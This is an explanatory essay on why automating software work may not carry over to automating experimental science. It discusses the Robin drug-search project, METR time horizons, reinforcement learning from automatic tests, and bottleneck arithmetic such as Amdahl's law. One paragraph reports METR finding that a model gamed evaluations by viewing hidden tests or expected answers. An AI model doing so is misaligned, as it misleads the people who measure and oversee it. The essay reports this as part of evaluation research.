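# Why automating software work may not transfer to automating experimental research

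## What does experimental research involve besides writing code?

Experimental research is the effort to find out how something works by deliberately changing it and measuring what happens. Chemists do this with reagents, psychologists with volunteers, and AI developers with small models they train to test an idea. Almost all of it involves software, and AI systems now write a great deal of software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code that entered the company's codebase as of May 2026. Many forecasters infer directly from figures like this that research as a whole will be automated. How far that inference holds depends on what researchers do when they are not writing code.

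### The research loop

Experimenters work in a cycle called the research loop. They form a hypothesis, design an experiment to test it, run the experiment, measure what happened, analyse the measurements, and use the results to form the next hypothesis.

A hypothesis is a statement that an observation could count against, such as "This drug makes retinal cells swallow more debris." Experimental design is the choice of what to change, what to hold constant and what to measure, so that the outcome can distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. Design mistakes are easy to miss because a badly designed experiment can still run without errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, gives the example of an AI agent (a program in which a language model takes many steps on its own) that changes its method, its dataset and a training setting all at once, then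 credits the improvement to the method. This doesn't test the agent's hypothesis, because any of the three changes could have caused the improvement.

Execution carries out the experimental design, and measurement turns the outcome into data. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stresses how raw those data are when they leave an instrument: spectra, microscope images, sensor logs and calibration records, with drift and faults mixed in. Analysis then covers two activities that people often conflate. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) separates statistical inference, which estimates quantities within an already specified model, from scientific inference, which looks for the explanation itself. Researchers use scientific inference to form the next hypothesis and decide whether the line of work is worth continuing.

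Some stages of research are much easier to automate than others. Musslick and colleagues name four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor or scattered inputs, a search too large to compute, the need for complicated hardware, and a goal that nobody can state precisely. Choosing a research question draws on scattered inputs, including colleagues' opinions, news and funding announcements. Finding the best experiment among all possible ones is a search problem. Recording from a living brain requires complicated hardware, and choosing between two scientific models can come down to personal preference. Programmers face most of these difficulties too, but their work rarely requires complicated hardware.

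### One drug search, from desk to bench

In a project at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, AI did most of the desk work and people did all of the bench work. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which used a system of AI agents, also called Robin, to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

The hypothesis and most of the design came from work done on a computer. Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive it, each with an assay (a laboratory test) for drugs that act on that mechanism. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to increase phagocytosis, the engulfing of debris, in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that keeps the retina healthy partly by clearing its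 waste. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers on that subject and on existing treatments, proposed 30 existing drugs, and ranked them in the same way.

The researchers then tested the top five candidates in the lab. Robin had suggested using fluorescent fragments of photoreceptor cells as the debris, but the team used beads because they were available. The beads light up only in the acid of a cell's digestive compartments, so a brighter cell has swallowed more of them. The researchers put 10,000 cells into each well of a plate, waited for them to cover the bottom, and left them for another seven days to form a proper layer and begin to mature. On the day of the test, they added the drug, waited an hour, added the beads, and waited three more hours. They then loosened the cells for ten minutes, washed them, and ran them through a flow cytometer, which passes cells through laser beams and records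 how brightly they glow.

The analysis was desk work again. A scientist uploaded the data and specified the kind of analysis, and Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, wrote and ran code to discard debris, clumps and dead cells and to compare each drug with a control. Human analysts make different choices at these steps, and Finch's choices varied from run to run, so Robin can do ten separate analyses of the same data and look for a consensus. One drug that raised phagocytosis was Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme rho kinase.

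Robin next suggested sequencing RNA from treated cells to see which genes had changed their activity. The team had to grow another culture, extract the RNA and sequence it. Finch then found a threefold rise in the activity of a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin also produced a new list of drugs. The team tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, a rho kinase inhibitor approved in Japan for glaucoma. In the 2025 preprint, Finch calculated a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis, while a human analyst calculated 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues mention one difference in method, a correction for background glow, but they call that background minimal, so the correction does not obviously explain such a large gap.

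Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, credit the AI with the whole intellectual framework and human researchers with the physical experiments. That is roughly fair, though people also chose the beads, picked the doses from the literature, did the first processing of the sequencing data and turned Robin's outlines into protocols precise enough to follow. Finch also relied on prompts that experts in the field had refined. The project took 2.5 months from conceiving Robin to submitting the paper, including building the software. It produced a drug candidate with good results in cell culture. Any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed out when the work appeared in *Nature*, and each of those would require another round of experiments.

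### Software work, computational experiments and physical experiments

Software work is writing, testing and maintaining code, which people can usually check by running it. An engineer who repairs an export button can press it to see whether it works. Finch's script for sorting cells was software work within a laboratory project, and most modern experiments include some.

Like software work, a computational experiment takes place entirely on computers, but its purpose is to answer a question that nobody has answered yet. A training script can be free of bugs and still test an idea that makes the model worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs such experiments in a loop. The agent proposes a change to the script that trains a model, such as a different architecture, and edits the script. It then runs the script for a fixed number of minutes, which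 keeps one bad idea from using up the computing budget, and checks the model's score on a validation test. It keeps the change if the score has improved and undoes it if the score has dropped. Either way, it logs the hypothesis, the result and the reasoning, and draws on that log when it starts again.

Every stage of the research loop can be done at a computer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven steps in machine-learning research, including acquiring datasets and writing a report. AI agents can already complete this loop without human involvement, according to *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026). The loop uses experiment compute, which is the computing power developers spend on test runs rather than on the final training of a model they release.

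A physical experiment acts on matter, living things or people, and needs materials, instruments and time. The test of ripasudil is a clear example, and an online psychology study is a less obvious one. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* describes an AI-driven loop for cognitive psychology, a field in which researchers write theories as programs and usually run their experiments over the internet. An inner loop fits competing models to the data by computation alone, but the data come from human participants, so there is no new evidence until they respond. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) makes the same distinction for laboratory science, where agents can automate much of the ideation, planning, design, analysis and writing, but laboratory validation remains a physical constraint.

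### The inference from code to science

One reason to expect research to follow software is how quickly coding was automated. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025 and 80 percent little more than a year later. Another reason is that coding is skilled intellectual work, similar to what researchers do at their desks. A good engineer has to make sense of a vague request, guess what is wrong with a system, test the guess and revise it. On this argument, the abilities that automated coding should also automate research, starting with research on AI itself, and better AI should then speed up the next round of research.

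Choosing what to investigate may matter more than carrying out the investigation. Anthropic concedes that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals, but argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If people supplied only the direction, each of them would steer far more work than before. AI may also eventually acquire research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked.

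The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, extends the argument with an example from mathematics. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the subject, without being able to pose profound questions or open up new fields. That limitation matters to mathematicians, who value new concepts more than a long list of settled conjectures. Patel argues that AI developers care little about theory and want a recipe that trains a better model, so a tireless search through many small ideas would be far more useful to them than to mathematicians.

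They can also tell when a recipe works. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, notes that a model's error in predicting unseen text directly measures progress in the first phase of training. Learning methods are general, so a better one tends to improve AI at many tasks at once. Patel expects AI systems that excel at this research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Anthropic also expects that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science.

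The argument therefore has to extend from software work to computational experiments, and then to physical ones. Critics already dispute the first step. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's article a "bait and switch" for presenting faster coding under human direction as a system that improves itself.

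If both crossings succeed, takeoff is fast, meaning that AI goes quickly from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Both endpoints are vague, and later writers have looked for firmer ones. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates growth in AI's capabilities from growth in its impact on the world, which may happen at a different speed.

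In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra considers what would happen if AI took over all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Cotra measures the impact by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely moves, then delivers centuries' worth of technology within months or even days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical side of its own production, and the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly or keep its old pace. Forecasters who know the arguments well still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about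 a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent.

Much of this disagreement is about bottlenecks, the stages or inputs that limit the speed of the whole process when everything else gets faster. Anthropic hit one when Claude began to write code faster than people could review it, and experimental science may have four others. Experiments may stay slow however much thinking goes into them, because chemists have to make the molecules and cells have to grow. Much laboratory skill may be tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, and language models learn mostly from words. Experimental findings may be harder to check than code, since a study can produce tidy data even if its design could never have shown its hypothesis to be wrong. Finally, laboratory robots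 may handle only the procedures their builders equipped them for. The chemical engineer Connor Coley (2026) describes this limit in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, where he calls the best of today's automated laboratories "fenced-in explorers".

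## Why was software work automated first?

AI agents learned to write code partly through a kind of training that needs tasks whose results can be checked quickly, cheaply and automatically. Such tasks are common in programming but scarce in laboratory science.

### How far the automation of coding has gone

Anthropic's figure of more than 80 percent counts lines in its production code that it could trace to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure for OpenAI similar to Anthropic's, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

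The share of code lines that AI writes exaggerates its share of the work, because engineers still decide what to build and review the results. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its data on whether the code works are more informative. In May 2026 Claude succeeded without correction in 76 percent of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged success. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, which took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

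The best-known outside measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains how it calculates this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages their successful times to get the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works, because the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

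AI models can finish much longer tasks than they could in 2023, measured by how long the tasks take a person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this time horizon at 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and at five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

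The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. METR's older set of 228 tasks had only 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

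Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are also self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. METR describes a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since an experienced employee who knows the project would be faster.

Models do much worse on the work that companies give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests they succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80 percent success and calculates that the task lengths based on METR's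 chart are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observes internally and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam estimated the METR figures from a broader index of benchmark scores, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). AI has automated most code writing but much less of the software engineer's job as a whole.

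### How a model learns from tests

Language models learn to program in two stages. In the first, they learn to predict text, including a large public record of programmers at work. GitHub, the website that hosts most of the world's software, received about one billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025. Each commit shows the code before and after the change, usually with a note on what the programmer was trying to do.

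The second stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A typical task looks like those in SWE-bench, a standard test of coding ability in which a model gets a real codebase and bug report and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Developers set up a sealed software environment containing the code as it was before a programmer fixed the bug. The model reads and edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and eventually submits a fix. A script then runs the tests and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The script deletes the environment and opens an identical one for the next attempt.

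The model's choices involve some chance, so attempts at the same task differ, and the training algorithm learns from the differences. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt scored 0.75 above average and each failing attempt 0.25 below. In a common version of the method, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. Nobody has to identify which of the several hundred steps in an attempt helped. Over many thousands of tasks, the steps that tend to lead to a pass become more common. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a large supply of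 tasks that the model can do some of the time.

This kind of training probably explains much of the recent acceleration. METR estimates that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 but every 89 days from 2024 on. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, suggests that the pace increased because AI companies rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training used a sizable share of their computing power. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is a little longer than 89 days and still far shorter than seven months, though METR has since changed the tasks.

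The same recipe works on some research tasks. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the comparisons between models and with a skilled person matter more than the 52-fold figure.

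A test only approximates what the developer wants, and a model can sometimes pass it without doing the work. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some tasks the model found ways to see the hidden tests or the expected answers. The time horizon METR measured depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts.

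### What programmers have that experimenters lack

Each part of this training depends on something that is easy to get in programming. The table compares software work with experiments on computers and with experiments on matter, living things or people.

| Feature | Software work | Computational experiments | Physical experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public record of the work | Billions of saved changes, with the code before and after | Papers, and often code and data; researchers rarely publish failed runs | Papers and protocols; much of the handling goes unrecorded |
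| Cheap, exact resets | A fresh copy of the same files in seconds | The same, though training runs vary with chance | New cells, samples or volunteers each time, never quite identical |
| Fast feedback | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for a small model, weeks for a large one | Hours to years |
| Automatic tests | Pass or fail on the project's own tests | A score, such as error on unseen data; more runs show whether an idea works elsewhere | Instrument readings that need interpretation |
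| Parallel copies | As many as the available chips can run | Fewer, since each copy may need many chips of its own | As many as the benches, instruments, materials and staff allow |
| Purely digital actions | All of them | All of them | Planning and analysis only |

Computational experiments are most like software work when the correct result is already known. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. A new idea for training a model has no published result to match, and a higher score on a small model may disappear on a large one, so whether faster coding speeds up AI research is a separate question.

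Physical experiments differ from software work much more. The cells in the Robin project needed more than a week on the plate before anyone could test a drug on them, and a failed test used them up. Eight attempts at one task would take either eight plates at once or two months of attempts one after another, and training requires thousands of tasks.

These features also matter after training. A comment under *METR Time Horizons* points out that people need a more reliable model when they can't easily tell whether it has succeeded, or when failure has serious consequences. A programmer can run the tests and restore a backup, so an agent that succeeds half the time is already useful for software, but it would be a poor choice for handling a patient's only tissue sample.

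### Mathematics as a test of the explanation

A simpler explanation might be that coding improved first because AI companies, which employ programmers and sell tools to them, worked hardest on it. Mathematics helps to distinguish the two explanations, because it has all the features in the table but a much smaller market.

Mathematics has a long public record, and an abandoned proof can be thrown away without harm. Mathematicians can also write proofs in a formal language that a program such as Lean checks line by line. This check is stricter than a software test, because a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug. A proof that passes establishes the theorem, provided that the formal statement matches what its author meant.

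AI has advanced about as dramatically in mathematics as in coding. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. By djbinder's count, that is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, the best of which had four. AI did not rely more than humans on counterexamples, which are often easy to check because a single case breaks the conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. This fits the explanation that automatic checks help AI advance, because a proof checker makes a long proof as easy to confirm as a counterexample.

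In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 of its agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they did about a century of work in total. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science also reports a dispute over credit, which doesn't affect the proof's validity. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

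The explanation also implies that AI should improve more slowly where nobody can check the work automatically. METR tested this in its November update with a few tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

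Yet models are also improving at judgement. METR rates the evaluation designs of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar". So some skill may spread from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't. METR has too few judgement tasks to say how quickly.

### Scientific data analysis as software work

The best reply in favor of scientific automation relies on that possibility. LatchBio's *Agentic biology is shaped like software* argues that one layer of work in biology, the analysis of measurements, is much like coding. An agent can write an analysis script, run it, inspect the output and try again. LatchBio makes data software for biologists, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but its argument is specific enough to examine.

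LatchBio's example is a study in which researchers turned connective-tissue cells from 55 autism patients into stem cells and grew those into brain organoids, small clumps of tissue that resemble the developing brain. They wanted to know how each patient's mutations affect development. No program could grade an answer to that question, but LatchBio breaks the analysis into parts that a program could grade. An agent could decide which cell lines to discard, find the genes whose activity changes most as the cells develop, and identify which of those genes matter when researchers suppress them. The program would compare the agent's choices with those in the published paper.

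LatchBio expects agents to develop judgement later, as they did in software. Coding agents first learned to write code that passed tests, and later began making sensible decisions about security and how the parts of a large system should work together, which no simple test covers. An agent that has handled the data itself should likewise be more likely to notice that a gene looks inactive only because some of the cells were less mature.

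An agent graded against a published paper earns full marks even if it repeats the researchers' mistakes. LatchBio concedes that even narrow tasks, such as sorting cells into types, rarely have one correct answer. This can matter a lot, as in the Robin project, where the AI analyst and a human analyst got very different figures from the same experiment. Checking a finding when no agreed answer exists is harder than training an agent to analyse data.

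This reply covers the analysis step of the research loop well, along with parts of design and of choosing the next hypothesis, but it leaves out execution and measurement. Even in LatchBio's own example, the agent has to stop halfway while people in a laboratory suppress the genes it picked and collect new data. LatchBio acknowledges that feedback becomes much weaker outside the analysis, and that autonomous science would need some control over the experiments themselves. It also argues that this limit will matter less over time, because laboratories' data output is growing exponentially and the cost of analysis is overtaking the cost of materials and preparation. That may well be true of gene sequencing, where one experiment produces more data than researchers can study. But a chemist who gets a single yield from each reaction has very little to analyse and still has to run the next reaction.

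## How much does faster thinking speed up a whole project?

When AI speeds up the desk work of research but not the bench work, the gain to the whole project depends on how much of the project's time goes to desk work. This gain is often small. Economists have a more flexible formula, in which extra thinking can partly make up for missing experiments.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic comes from computer design. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to build much faster computers by linking many processors together. Amdahl (1967), at IBM, replied that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were for housekeeping, such as managing data, and had to be done one step at a time. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that extra processors could never make the whole job more than five to seven times faster.

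Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the limit is easy to derive. Suppose a project takes a time T, and a share s of that time goes on work that a new tool doesn't affect. The tool makes everything else k times faster. The project now takes sT + (1 − s)T/k, and dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, (1 − s)/k shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/s but never exceeds it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

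Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 at the desk and 70 at the bench. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, that work takes three days and the whole project takes 73, which is 1.37 times faster. Making the desk work instant would save only three more days, so the project would take 70 days, 1.43 times faster than the original.

The result depends heavily on s, which is usually a guess. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy supposes that AI could address about 30 percent of what slows down commercial aviation, where companies also have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. That would make progress at most about 1.4 times as fast. For pure mathematics, Duraisamy guesses 90 percent, which would make progress at most ten times as fast. But by djbinder's count, the recent wave of AI results included solutions to famous open problems at 16 times the previous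 record rate. Famous problems are only a small part of mathematics, but either AI could reach more than 90 percent of the work or a fixed share is the wrong way to describe what AI can do.

Researchers can also underestimate s by counting only the hours they spend at the bench. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists legal agreements between universities, approvals to use protected genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review, each of which can take months or longer. The law also doesn't account for stages that overlap. If a scientist plans the analysis while the cells are still growing, planning ten times faster doesn't produce the result any sooner.

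### Fewer rounds and bigger projects

The 100-day example also holds the amount of bench work fixed. Suppose the project consists of ten rounds, each with three days at the desk and seven at the bench, and that better thinking halves the number of rounds. If desk work is also ten times faster, the five rounds take 35 days at the bench and 1.5 at the desk, so the project takes 36.5 days and is 2.7 times faster. Most of the gain comes from having fewer rounds, since halving them alone would save 50 days and faster desk work alone would save 27.

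Better thinking can therefore do more for a project than quicker thinking, if it reduces the number of experiments. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, model a research team's productivity as the product of its productivity at four stages: asking questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. In this model, a team that designs experiments twice as well gets twice the output, even if each test takes as long as before. But they expect some of these stages to keep depending on human judgement, so they don't conclude that AI will easily deliver such gains.

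The other way to escape Amdahl's limit is to take on a bigger project. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three engineering and physics simulations that ran on 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work was sequential, so Amdahl's formula allowed speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's group achieved more than 1,000 on all three. They had given the larger machine a larger problem, and they compared its time with what a single processor would have needed for the same problem. Gustafson argued that people normally use a faster computer this way, keeping the running time about the same and asking for a finer grid or more time steps.

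A research team could likewise keep to its 100 days and, with desk work ten times faster, do what used to be 300 days of thinking alongside the same 70 days of experiments. By Gustafson's measure, it would complete 370 days' worth of work in 100 days, a speed-up of 3.7 instead of 1.37. But the team may not make 3.7 times as many findings, because that depends on how well the extra thinking can replace experiments.

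### The economists' formula

Economists measure how well one input replaces another with the constant-elasticity production function, which they developed to describe how firms combine workers and machines. Applied to research, it is

Y = [a E^r + (1 − a) L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, E is the amount of experiments and L is the amount of thinking. Both inputs are scaled to equal 1 today, so today's output is also 1. The weight on experiments, a, is between 0 and 1. The parameter r sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 0.5 and thinking becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to experiments, researchers raise the ratio of thinking to experiments by only about 5 percent.

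At r = 1, thinking and experiments are interchangeable. As r approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes the product E^a × L^(1−a). Below 0, the elasticity is less than 1, and each input limits how much the other can raise output. With equal weights, r = −1 and experiments unchanged, ten times more thinking reduces L^r from 1 to 0.1. The average of 1 and 0.1 is 0.55, and raising that to the power −1 gives an output of 1.8. As thinking increases without limit, L^r approaches 0, the average approaches 0.5, and output approaches its cap of 2.

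The table gives output, as a multiple of today's, when the amount of experiments stays fixed and a = 0.5.

| r | Elasticity | Twice the thinking | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No cap |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Benjamin Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that Amdahl's law is the case r = −1. With a = 0.7, the formula gives the same 1.37 and 1.43 as the 100-day project. Applying Amdahl's law to research therefore assumes r = −1, which is a fairly pessimistic value.

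Jones thinks that value is about right for research in general. An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found r below 0 in all of them, with a median of about −1. That study looked at differences between the people on a team, though, not differences in how much computing or experimenting the team did. Jones also points out that inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better.

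Evidence from the wider economy also favours values below 0. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles I. Jones and Christopher Tonetti cite estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital that range from 0.3 to 0.7. They also report that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' dramatic ones to "weak links", Jones and Tonetti's term for the tasks that hold back everything else. For AI companies, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates an elasticity of either 2.58 or about zero, depending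 on how it defines the inputs.

### Where the formulas mislead

Economists often estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while forecasts about AI involve increases of a thousandfold or more, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the table, doubling the thinking multiplies output by 1.41 if r = 0 and by 1.33 if r = −1, a difference that would be hard to detect from output alone. With unlimited thinking, output has no cap if r = 0 but can at most double if r = −1. Nothing guarantees that r stays constant over a thousandfold increase, and Forethought says economists chose the formula more for its convenient mathematics than for its fit to data.

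The data also describe hiring more workers of the usual ability, so they show little about what happens when every researcher becomes much more capable or thinks much faster. Forethought expects research to gain more from ability than manufacturing does, and that seems right for choosing experiments. Ability helps much less with a step like growing cells, where the wait is the same for everyone.

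Both formulas also describe a single way of working, in which every input is essential. Forethought argues that researchers may have several routes to the same goal and need only one that avoids the bottleneck. If one method needs slow experiments and another needs mostly thinking, faster thinking makes the second more attractive, and once researchers switch to it, the first method's value of r no longer matters. This objection is stronger in some fields than in others. An AI developer may be able to learn from smaller test runs, but a company that wants to sell a drug can't avoid clinical trials.

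The economists' formula can also overestimate output. If E and L both double, Y doubles, which makes sense in manufacturing, where a second identical factory doubles production. But Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams with the same inputs could make the same discovery, and the second copy would be almost worthless. A million AI researchers would have to divide the work to avoid repeating each other, and neither formula accounts for the effort that would take.

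### Why bottlenecks loosen slowly

Faster thinking makes experiments more valuable. In the r = −1 row of the table, doubling the number of experiments today would raise output by a third. With ten times more thinking, doubling the experiments raises output by 83 percent, because many more good ideas are waiting to be tested. A laboratory in that position has a strong reason to move money and staff from desk work to experiments.

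Benjamin Jones calculates how much such a shift can add. Suppose machines of all kinds take a third of a research budget, people take the rest, and r = −1. If the machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, Amdahl's limit would be 1.5. But their work would then cost almost nothing, so the team could spend that third of its budget on hiring 50% more people. That raises the limit to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. If AI did only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes, buildings and materials accounted for the rest, the limit after the same shift in spending would be 1.44.

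The same thing happens across whole economies, where economists call it Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive, so their share of spending fell and the share spent on slowly improving services rose. Spending more on services doesn't by itself make them improve quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* concludes that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

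The larger gains come when machines take over the slow tasks. In Jones's model, again with r = −1 and a third of the budget going to machines, infinitely capable AI that took over 25 percent of the tasks people now do would speed up research at most fourfold. If it took over 90 percent, the limit would be 225-fold. Historical evidence also supports the importance of automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American business had stayed as it was in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth over the next seven decades would not have happened, even with machines improving at their actual pace. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated and when.

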